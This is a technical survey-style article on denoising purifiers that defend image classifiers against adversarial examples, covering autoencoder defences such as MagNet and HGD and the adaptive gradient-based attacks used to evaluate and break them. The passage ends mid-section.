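# Denoising defences against adversarial examples, from autoencoders to diffusion models, and the adaptive attacks on them

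## Adversarial examples, denoisers and the attacks used to test them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy demonstrated such inputs for neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since tested attacks and defences mainly on image classifiers. A denoising defence uses a learned model, the purifier, to restore the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The published accuracy of a single purifier can vary by tens of percentage points depending on the attack, so the attacks need as much explanation as the defences.

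### Budgets and accuracy

Let $x$ be a clean image with true label $y$ and pixel values between 0 and 1. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls $x' = x + \delta$ adversarial if it is close to $x$ under some distance and the classifier gives it a label other than $y$. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one.

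The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ makes "close" precise. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, the usual choices are $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\ell_2$ with $\epsilon = 0.5$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget. On a 224 by 224 image, the same change per pixel has length 12.2. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, give this as a reason to prefer $\ell_\infty$ when image sizes vary, since $\ell_2$ distance accumulates over the pixels, unlike $\ell_\infty$ distance.

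Neither norm describes real attackers well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes this but defends the norms because the budgets make claims testable, and because a system that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

Write $f$ for the purifier and $g$ for the classifier, so that the defended system is $g(f(x))$. The budget applies to what goes into $f$. The purifier itself may move the image much further than $\epsilon$, and many do. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images for which $g(f(x)) = y$. True robust accuracy is the share that no permitted perturbation can flip:

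$$R(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{g(f(x+\delta)) = y\}\Big].$$

Since $\delta = 0$ is always permitted, clean accuracy caps robust accuracy, and a purifier that wipes out detail pays for it in both.

Adversarial training, the main alternative, changes the classifier itself. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the weights $\theta$ that minimise $\mathbb{E}[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$. This requires attacking the training images throughout training and fixing the type of perturbation in advance. Purification leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, and the purifier $f$ is usually trained without reference to any attack, so one purifier could in principle serve many classifiers and perturbation budgets.

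### What an ideal denoiser computes

Suppose nature draws a clean image $x$ from a density $p$ and someone adds Gaussian noise, $\tilde{x} = x + \sigma n$, where each entry of $n$ is an independent standard normal variable. Many clean images could lie behind the same $\tilde{x}$. Bayes' rule gives their relative plausibility, the posterior:

$$p(x \mid \tilde{x}) \propto p(x)\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\tilde{x}-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

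A candidate scores highly if it is a likely image in its own right and also lies near $\tilde{x}$. A denoiser that must return one image and wants the smallest expected squared error should return the posterior mean. Tweedie's formula expresses that mean through the density $p_\sigma$ of noisy images:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}] = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2\, \nabla_{\tilde{x}} \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}).$$

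The gradient on the right is the score function. The identity follows from differentiating the noisy density $p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(\tilde{x}-x)\,dx$, where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density. Differentiating $\varphi_\sigma$ gives a factor $(x-\tilde{x})/\sigma^2$, and dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ turns the integral into a posterior average, so $\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = (\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}] - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$. An ideal denoiser therefore moves a noisy image in the direction of increasing log-density.

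Suppose there are only two clean "images", the numbers $-1$ and $+1$, and they are equally common. The posterior mean is then $\tanh(\tilde{x}/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an input of 0.4 goes to 0.92, most of the way to the nearer clean value, but an input of 0 goes to 0, which is not a clean image. When the evidence is ambiguous, the mean blends the candidates, which appears as blur in photographs. Drawing a random sample from the posterior avoids the blur but makes the output random. Diffusion models, which chain many small denoising steps with fresh noise, come closer to this kind of sampling. The slope of the toy denoiser at 0, where the two candidates are equally likely, is $1/\sigma^2 = 4$, so even this perfect denoiser magnifies a small change near 0 about fourfold, which an attacker can use.

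Nobody can write down $p$ for photographs, but a network can learn the posterior mean from examples. Denoising training takes clean images, adds known noise and adjusts the network $D_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D_\theta(x + \sigma n) - x\|^2 .$$

The conditional mean minimises expected squared error, so with enough data and capacity $D_\theta$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}]$. Diffusion models usually predict the noise instead of the image. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give the objective as $\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, averaged over noise levels $t$, where $\varepsilon$ is the added noise. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the image, since a noise estimate $\hat{n}$ gives the image estimate $\tilde{x} - \sigma\hat{n}$. By Tweedie's formula, it also gives the score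 estimate $-\hat{n}/\sigma$.

This optimality holds for Gaussian noise that is independent of the image. An attacker chooses $\delta$ using the image, the label and possibly the purifier, and the training objective does not include removing such perturbations. Whether a good denoiser also removes them must therefore be tested by experiment, and the answer depends on the strength of the attack.

### What the attacker knows

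Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe three types of attacker against systems that try to detect adversarial inputs, and the same types apply to purifiers. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that $f$ exists and computes $\delta$ against $g$ alone. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the purifier was trained but lacks its weights, so it trains a substitute purifier, attacks that, and relies on transfer, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool others. A perfect-knowledge, or white-box, attacker has all the weights of $f$ and $g$ and attacks them together.

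Accuracy against a zero-knowledge attacker is almost no evidence that a defence works. The attacker tunes the perturbation to the exact image that $g$ would have received without the defence, but $f$ passes $g$ a different image, and almost any disturbance of the input may spoil the perturbation. Mixup Inference, which blends the input with other images and averages the predictions, scored 63.4% on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 against an attacker who ignored the blending. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) sent gradients through the blending step in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same classifier without the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors fail even against it. Carlini and colleagues report that the two regret not making this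 plain, since later papers cited the scenario as a legitimate test.

The underlying rule is Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century maxim of cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the system. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying. Random numbers that a purifier draws afresh for every input meet both conditions, so the white-box attacker of Athalye and colleagues knows their distribution but not their values. A fixed random vector added to every output would fail the second condition, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

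Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to weaker attackers, but the converse does not hold. Limited-knowledge attacks are still useful because they can test the purifier without needing its gradients.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

Most white-box attacks on images are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). Against a purified classifier under an $\ell_\infty$ budget it runs as follows.

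1. Start from a random point $x_0$ within $\epsilon$ of the clean image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss of the whole system, $v_i = \nabla_{x_i} L(g(f(x_i)), y)$.
3. Step uphill and return to the budget: $x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its clean value and to the valid range.
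4. Repeat for a set number of steps, and count a success if $g(f(x'))\neq y$ for the final image $x'$.

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the step follows $v_i/\|v_i\|_2$, and $\Pi$ shrinks any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. In both cases, the attacker moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given step length in that norm.

Carlini and colleagues report that at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. They recommend doubling the number of steps as a check, because an attack that then finds more adversarial examples had not converged. Mądry and colleagues provided the case for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that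 no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from plain classifiers, some adversarially trained and some not. Putting a purifier in front of the classifier changes the loss, so the conjecture does not automatically apply.

AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the model's outputs, so that different papers can report comparable numbers. It suits deterministic classifiers, but the standard version can overestimate the robustness of a purifier with random steps. Lee and Kim tested ADP, a purifier that denoises by noisy steps along a learned score, on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. Accuracy was 59.5% under AutoAttack and 33.5% under PGD with averaged gradients.

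### Obfuscated gradients

Step 2 of PGD needs a gradient through the purifier. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y) = J_f(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\big|_{z=f(x)},$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. If $J_f$ is missing, wrong or extremely noisy, PGD wanders and the defence looks strong. The adversarial examples are still there. Athalye and colleagues call this condition obfuscated gradients and describe three forms. Shattered gradients do not exist or point the wrong way, for instance because the purifier rounds its values. Stochastic gradients change with every random draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a purifier feeds its output back into itself many times, so that the derivative becomes a long product. An iterative, randomised purifier can suffer from several of these at once.

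Seven of the nine defences with white-box claims at ICLR 2018 relied on this effect. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other in part.

They also list symptoms: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to gradients beat white-box attacks, random search within the budget finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, a larger budget brings no more successes, or an unlimited budget brings less than 100% success. The last symptom is decisive, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on a plain grey image.

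Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, showed clear signs of gradient masking. With adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% against its designers' white-box attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, but adversarial examples transferred from a different model cut this to 67%. An attack using a repaired gradient cut it to 30%, below the 47% of an adversarially trained classifier with no encoding.

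### Repairing the gradient: BPDA and EOT

The repair for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier forwards and, on the way back, uses the derivative of some smooth function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding the substitute was a ramp in place of a staircase. For a denoiser the usual substitute is the identity, which amounts to setting $J_f$ to the identity matrix:

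$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\big|_{z=f(x)}.$$

The attacker purifies the image, finds the change to the purified image that would most damage the classifier's prediction, and makes that change to the original. The forward pass must use the real purifier. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked far worse or not at all when it used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes.

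BPDA replaces the denoiser's derivative with the identity's, on the rationale that a denoiser returns roughly what it received, $f(x) \approx x$. But PGD uses derivatives, and two functions with close values can have very different derivatives. For example, if images have two pixels and the first is always near 0, the purifier $f(x_1, x_2) = (0, x_2)$ satisfies $f(x) \approx x$. If the classifier's loss is $10z_1 + z_2$, where $z$ is the purifier's output, then under an $\ell_2$ budget BPDA puts 99.5% of the perturbation's length on the first pixel, which the purifier erases. The change that reaches the classifier is a tenth of the size the budget allows.

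Learned purifiers can also hold up against BPDA but fail when the attack uses their exact gradients. Lee and Kim tested DISCO, which rebuilds the image with a learned implicit function, on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. Its accuracy was 47.2% under BPDA but fell to 0% when the attack computed gradients through the purifier itself. High accuracy against BPDA alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the exact gradient is available.

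Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If $f_r$ is the purifier with random draw $r$, the attacker averages the gradient over $n$ draws at every step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(g(f_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(g(f_{r_j}(x)), y).$$

The averaging has to happen inside each step of the attack. Mixup Inference's evaluation had instead averaged several finished perturbations, which gains little when each comes from an attack that failed by itself. Averaging inside each step made a large difference against ME-Net, a purifier that drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture by matrix estimation. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 with 200 steps of PGD. BPDA alone reduced accuracy to 35%, about what ME-Net had reported, and BPDA with EOT over 40 draws reduced it to 15%. For a version with adversarial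 training, the figures were 50% and 32%.

The ME-Net study also complicates the usual justification of BPDA, which is that $f(x)$ resembles $x$. Tramèr and colleagues found that one reconstruction method returned roughly the image with the masked pixels still missing, which did not really resemble the input. The attack still worked well when it used the identity for the backward pass, and a more faithful derivative through the masking step did slightly worse. Such resemblance is thus neither enough for BPDA to work nor strictly necessary.

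EOT relies on the averaged gradient pointing towards a perturbation that works. Suppose that the loss is $r\delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at equal odds, and that the label flips once $r\delta$ exceeds half the budget. A full-budget perturbation then fools the system on half of all draws, yet the averaged gradient is zero everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. Real purifiers are not so evenly balanced, but different draws can still call for quite different perturbations. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found a mean correlation of only 0.17 on CIFAR-10 between the perturbation from PGD with EOT and the one from an attacker who knew the purifier's random draw in advance. They attribute the gap to gradient masking. Some of the gap arises because the EOT attacker does not know the draw, a limitation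 every attacker shares if the draw stays secret, so the low correlation does not by itself prove that EOT missed a better perturbation.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Any attack $A$ tries one perturbation, or a few, out of all that the budget permits. The accuracy left standing therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{g(f(x + A(x))) = y\}\big] \;\ge\; R(\epsilon),$$

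with equality only if the attack finds an adversarial perturbation wherever one exists. Computing the minimum in $R(\epsilon)$ exactly is out of reach for most networks. (For a random purifier one must also decide how many draws an attack has to fool before it counts.) Every published figure also carries sampling error, which matters when an attack is so slow that researchers test only part of the data: on the 512 images that Lee and Kim used, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

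The upper bound on robust accuracy can only fall as attacks improve. One better attack is enough to lower it, so a defender has to rule out every attack. A fair evaluation uses several different attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail, because separate averages for each attack would hide images on which only one succeeds. Two defences with robust accuracies of 60% and 50% cannot be ranked if the 60% was measured with the weaker attack. A guaranteed lower bound requires a theorem, such as one showing that no perturbation within a certified radius can change the predicted label. Most purifiers have no such guarantee.

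## Autoencoder defences: MagNet and the high-level representation guided denoiser

The earliest learned purifiers were autoencoders. An autoencoder encodes an image as a hidden representation, often a much smaller one, and decodes it back into an image. A denoising autoencoder learns to recover clean images from corrupted ones. Researchers proposed several defences of this kind between 2014 and 2018. By April 2018 attackers had broken two prominent ones, MagNet and the high-level representation guided denoiser, and both are now mainly of historical interest.

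### Stacking an autoencoder on a classifier

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial examples from MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They used four small classifiers, each of which misclassified at least 99.6% of the examples made against it. They trained an autoencoder to map adversarial images back to the originals and clean images to themselves. This cut the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.7% when the test and training examples were made against the same classifier, and to at most 9.2% when they were made against different ones. An autoencoder trained only with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 did nearly as well, with error rates between 4.9% and 11.5%.

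Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network. The attack succeeded with smaller perturbations than the classifier alone had required, so adding the autoencoder had made the system easier to attack. The average distortion, by their measure, fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for the smallest classifier and from 0.095 to 0.038 for a convolutional one.

This is possible because the stack $g(f(x))$ is an ordinary feed-forward network with its own decision boundary. Let $m(z)$ be the classifier's margin, the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so that the label flips when $m$ falls below zero. To first order, the shortest Euclidean perturbation that flips the stack has length

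$$\frac{m(f(x))}{\|J_f(x)^{\top}\nabla m(f(x))\|_2},$$

compared with $m(x)/\|\nabla m(x)\|_2$ for the classifier alone. A good autoencoder returns clean images almost unchanged, so the two numerators are similar and the derivative $J_f$ decides the matter. If $f$ shrinks changes in the directions to which the classifier is sensitive, the stack is harder to attack, and if it stretches them, the stack is easier to attack. Training teaches $f$ to undo perturbations computed against $g$, but leaves its slope in other directions largely unconstrained. Gu and Rigazio offered a similar explanation: the autoencoder learns without knowledge of the classification task and so has more "blind spots" with respect to it.

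They instead dropped the separate purifier and penalised large derivatives in every layer while training the classifier. For the smallest network, this raised the average distortion from 0.084 to 0.107, but also raised clean error from 1.8% to 2.3%. Adversarial examples still existed for essentially every image.

### How MagNet works

Meng and Chen (2017) returned to the separate purifier in *MagNet* and trained it only on clean images, so that it would not depend on any particular attack. They assumed that natural images lie near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Under this assumption, a classifier can fail on an input far from the manifold because it has no option to reject it, or on an input near the manifold because it generalises badly there. MagNet uses detectors to reject the distant inputs and a "reformer" to purify the close ones.

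The first detector measures reconstruction error. An autoencoder $a$ trained on clean images should reproduce them well and reproduce unfamiliar inputs badly, so the detector rejects $x$ if

$$E(x) = \|x - a(x)\|_p$$

exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold on held-out clean images so that each detector wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of them on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

Small perturbations may leave $E(x)$ low, so a second detector compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. Let $P$ be the predicted class probabilities for $x$, $Q$ those for $a(x)$, and $M$ their average. The detector rejects $x$ if the Jensen–Shannon divergence

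$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

is too large, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Confident classifiers put nearly all probability on one class, which can hide a difference between the two predictions. Meng and Chen therefore divided the class scores by a temperature of 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities.

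An input $x$ that passes every detector goes to the reformer, an autoencoder, and the classifier labels the autoencoder's output $a(x)$. The MNIST version used two reconstruction detectors, while the CIFAR-10 version used one reconstruction detector and two divergence detectors. Clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

Meng and Chen tested MagNet against zero-knowledge attackers. The strongest attack was Carlini and Wagner's (C&W), which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Without MagNet, it reduced accuracy to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With MagNet, accuracy against the $\ell_2$ version was 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. The lowest accuracy with MagNet against any attack was 92.0% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10.

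These scores count an adversarial image as a success if MagNet either classified it correctly or rejected it, so they are not robust accuracies in the usual sense. The CIFAR-10 system could therefore score 100% against one large single-step attack while classifying only 86.8% of clean images correctly. Some of the MNIST attacks were also very weak, leaving the undefended classifier with accuracies between 72% and 97% at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.005 and 0.01.

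### Choosing an autoencoder at random

Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet could withstand a white-box attacker. When they ran the C&W attack through a known reformer on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to essentially 0%. They argued that such a result was to be expected for any defence, since a classifier with a purifier is just another imperfect classifier. Their proposal was to keep the autoencoder's identity secret, much as a cipher keeps its key secret. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or image. To keep them different from one another, the training loss rewards disagreement:

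$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}(x, a_i(x)) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(a_i(x), \tfrac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j(x)\Big),$$

where MSE is mean squared error and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward.

With eight autoencoders and no detectors, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% to 82% when the attacker targeted one autoencoder and the defender chose among all eight. Examples made against one autoencoder rarely fooled the other seven, where accuracy was above 90%. Accuracy is zero the one time in eight that the defender picks the targeted autoencoder and about 93% otherwise, which averages to 81%. The test did not include an attacker who targets all eight together. It also used the C&W attack at its lowest confidence setting, which stops as soon as the label flips and so produces examples that transfer poorly.

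### Attackers who train their own autoencoders

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, supplied the missing attacker. They accepted MagNet's terms, those of a limited-knowledge attacker. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and searched for one perturbation that would work against all of them. Write $r_j$ for the attacker's reformers, $D_j$ for the detectors' scores, $\tau_j$ for their thresholds, $Z$ for the class scores and $t$ for the target class. The attack minimises

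$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(r_j(x'))_i - Z(r_j(x'))_t,\, -\kappa\Big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

The second term pushes the target class to score highest after every reconstruction, by a margin of $\kappa = 1$. The third penalises any detector score above its threshold. The weights $c$ and $d$ come from a search. Carlini and Wagner also made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that examples that passed their detectors would be likely to pass the defender's.

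The attack used random target classes on the first 1,000 test images. It succeeded on 99% of MNIST images with a mean $\ell_2$ distortion of 2.25, compared with 1.64 for the undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 100%, with a mean distortion of 0.45 compared with 0.30. MagNet thus forced the attacker to make perturbations 37% and 50% longer, and the CIFAR-10 mean still fell below the usual budget of 0.5. (The released MagNet code lacked the CIFAR-10 defence, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it from the published description.)

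Keeping the choice of autoencoder secret failed as a defence because the autoencoders shared weaknesses. The earlier adversarial examples were fragile because they were overfitted to one autoencoder, and optimising over 32 fixed this. An autoencoder trained on similar data is a good substitute for the defender's, whereas a nearly correct cipher key is useless.

### Attackers who have never heard of MagNet

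MagNet also failed against attackers who didn't know about it, the setting where it had looked strongest. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the bare classifier and passed the results to the defended system. They used EAD, which extends the C&W objective with a penalty $\beta\|\delta\|_1$ on the sum of absolute pixel changes. After every gradient step, EAD sets any pixel change smaller than $\beta$ to zero and shrinks the others by $\beta$, so the perturbation concentrates on the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

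The best EAD setting got past MagNet on 90.2% of MNIST images and 79.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% and 52% for the best C&W setting. EAD's advantage may come partly from larger perturbations, since its successful perturbations on MNIST had a mean $\ell_2$ length of 2.80, compared with 1.48 for C&W. Training the autoencoders with an $\ell_1$ loss did not help, so the $\ell_2$ loss was not the cause of MagNet's weakness. Wider autoencoders raised the best EAD success rate on CIFAR-10 to 93.7%.

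Success depended on the attack's confidence, the margin by which the wrong class must beat the true one. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, give MagNet's accuracy at a range of confidence levels, again counting rejections as correct:

| Dataset | Confidence | Accuracy against C&W | Accuracy against EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 98.7% | 78.1% |
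| MNIST | 15 | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| MNIST | 40 | 98.5% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.1% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 97.3% | 90.4% |

The reformer repairs images that have barely crossed the decision boundary, and the detectors catch those that have gone far beyond it. Examples of medium confidence are too strong for the reformer and too subtle for the detectors. Meng and Chen had already seen accuracy dip at medium confidence on CIFAR-10, but in their tests it stayed above 80% against C&W at every confidence level. Hsu and colleagues tried to catch these examples with another detector, based on the mutual information between the two predictions. At confidence 15 on MNIST it raised accuracy against EAD from 9.7% to 41.8%, but on CIFAR-10 it added at most 3.8 points.

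The CIFAR-10 figures need some caution. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the published results when they trained their own copy of MagNet, and their copy was already much weaker against C&W. The two 2018 studies share authors and report the same clean accuracies for MagNet, so they are not independent replications. The MNIST result is more reliable, because the same copy held C&W to a 10% success rate while EAD reached 90.2%.

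### Error amplification and the guided denoiser

MagNet's tests used small images. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, turned to ImageNet and found that an ordinary autoencoder lost too much detail, cutting the clean accuracy of the classifier, Inception v3, from 76.7% to 58.3%. They replaced it with a U-Net, a network whose shortcut connections carry fine detail from the encoder directly to the decoder. It predicts the perturbation instead of the whole image, and subtracting the prediction from the input gives the purified image:

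$$\hat{x} = x' - d_\theta(x').$$

Clean accuracy recovered to 75.3%, but the U-Net gave little protection when trained with a loss that compared pixels. Against perturbations of 16/255 computed on known classifiers, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 14.4%.

Liao and colleagues traced the problem to what they call error amplification. For each layer $l$ of the classifier they measured the relative disturbance

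$$E_l = \frac{\|g_l(\hat{x}) - g_l(x)\|}{\|g_l(x)\|},$$

where $g_l$ is the output of that layer. On 30 attacked images, the small error that the denoiser left behind grew from layer to layer. By the top layer it was close to the disturbance from the unpurified adversarial image and far above that from random noise. Modest growth per layer is enough to do this: if each of twenty layers magnified the relative error by a factor of 1.2, an error of 1% would become one of 38%. Random noise grows less because it is not aligned with the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive.

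The remedy was to compute the loss where the damage appears. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) minimises

$$L = \|g_l(\hat{x}) - g_l(x)\|_1$$

for a layer near the top of the classifier, either the last convolutional layer or the class scores themselves. The classifier's weights stay fixed. For training, Liao and colleagues took 30,000 ImageNet images and made 210,000 adversarial versions in advance. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, and iterated versions with two, four or eight steps, all computed against three undefended classifiers or combinations of them.

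The version guided by class scores had 76.2% clean accuracy. Against attacks computed on classifiers from the training set, it had 75.2% accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ budget 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255. An adversarially trained Inception v3 had 69.8% and 58.0% on the same images. The denoiser also worked with a different classifier and on 250 classes that Liao and colleagues had left out of its training. Its outputs differed more from the clean images, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial inputs did. It removed part of the perturbation and added a new one that moved the classifier's prediction back towards the correct class.

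Liao and colleagues called the first set of attacks "white-box", but acknowledged in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call them "oblivious", or zero-knowledge. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) misses this distinction and repeats the claim of white-box robustness in its description of HGD.

### First place in the competition, 0% in a white-box test

HGD's best-known success came in a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Attackers could neither inspect nor query the defences. The HGD team combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser,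 and came first among 107 defences with an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 92.4% for the runner-up.

The average covered 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones, and the targeted ones were generally much weaker. HGD, the winning entry, had an accuracy of only 11.8% against the attack that hurt it most. The highest worst-case accuracy of any defence was 53.6%, from an entry that finished 24th. Worst-case accuracy is more relevant than the average because a real attacker can choose the attack.

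Athalye and Carlini (2018) then attacked the released denoiser and classifier together in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. The denoiser is differentiable and has no random steps, so they needed neither BPDA nor averaging. Unmodified PGD on ImageNet at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded on 100% of images. Athalye and Carlini note that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had also found the defence ineffective. Uesato and colleagues' attack estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points, so it doesn't need to differentiate the defence.

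Liao and colleagues defended HGD by arguing that resistance to black-box attacks is more desirable than resistance to white-box ones, because attackers of practical systems seldom have the model's weights. Kurakin and colleagues accepted that preprocessing fails against white-box attacks but can be effective against black-box ones. Athalye and Carlini replied that even a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use, and that defences which fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box tests too. The attack on MagNet supports their reply, since it needed only a copy of the defence that the attackers had built themselves. The competition could not test attacks of this kind, because its attackers did not know which defences they would face.

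### Training on a fixed set of attacks

HGD's training explains much of the gap between 75% and 0%. The denoiser learned to undo perturbations $\delta_x$ that were computed once, against classifiers that had no denoiser. A white-box attacker attacks the denoiser and classifier together, so the best perturbation depends on the denoiser's weights $\theta$. That perturbation changes as training updates $\theta$, but the training set stays the same. Good results on new images, classes and classifiers do not show robustness to this attack, because the perturbations in all those tests came from the same few procedures.

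APE-GAN, a 2017 purifier trained on FGSM examples, failed in the same way. Carlini and Wagner ran their standard attack on the purifier and classifier together, and it succeeded on every image. The mean $\ell_2$ distortion was 2.17 on MNIST and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.04 and 0.43 without the purifier. The attack also caused the purifier to increase the distortion, so the purified images were further from the originals than the adversarial inputs were.

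Leaving adversarial examples out of the training does not solve the problem either, as MagNet and the Gaussian-noise autoencoder of Gu and Rigazio show. The alternative is to recompute the attacks against the combined system as the purifier learns. Liao and colleagues had suggested generating attacks during training as future work. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a method of this kind that updates only the purifier. It also reports that adding a purifier can make a classifier less robust to white-box attacks, and gives static training examples as one likely cause. Later work applied adversarial training to diffusion purifiers as well. A purifier trained this way takes on the drawbacks of adversarial training, which purification was supposed to avoid.

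## Searching for a nearby natural image: Defense-GAN, PixelDefend and Langevin sampling

An autoencoder purifies an image in a single pass, and its output need not look like a natural image. From 2017 onwards, several groups replaced this pass with a search. They trained a generative model on clean images to learn how likely different images are, then searched near the input for an image with high probability under the model. The classifier then labelled that image.

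A purifier of this kind tries to solve some version of

$$f(x') = \arg\max_{x}\;\big[\log p(x) - \lambda\, d(x, x')\big],$$

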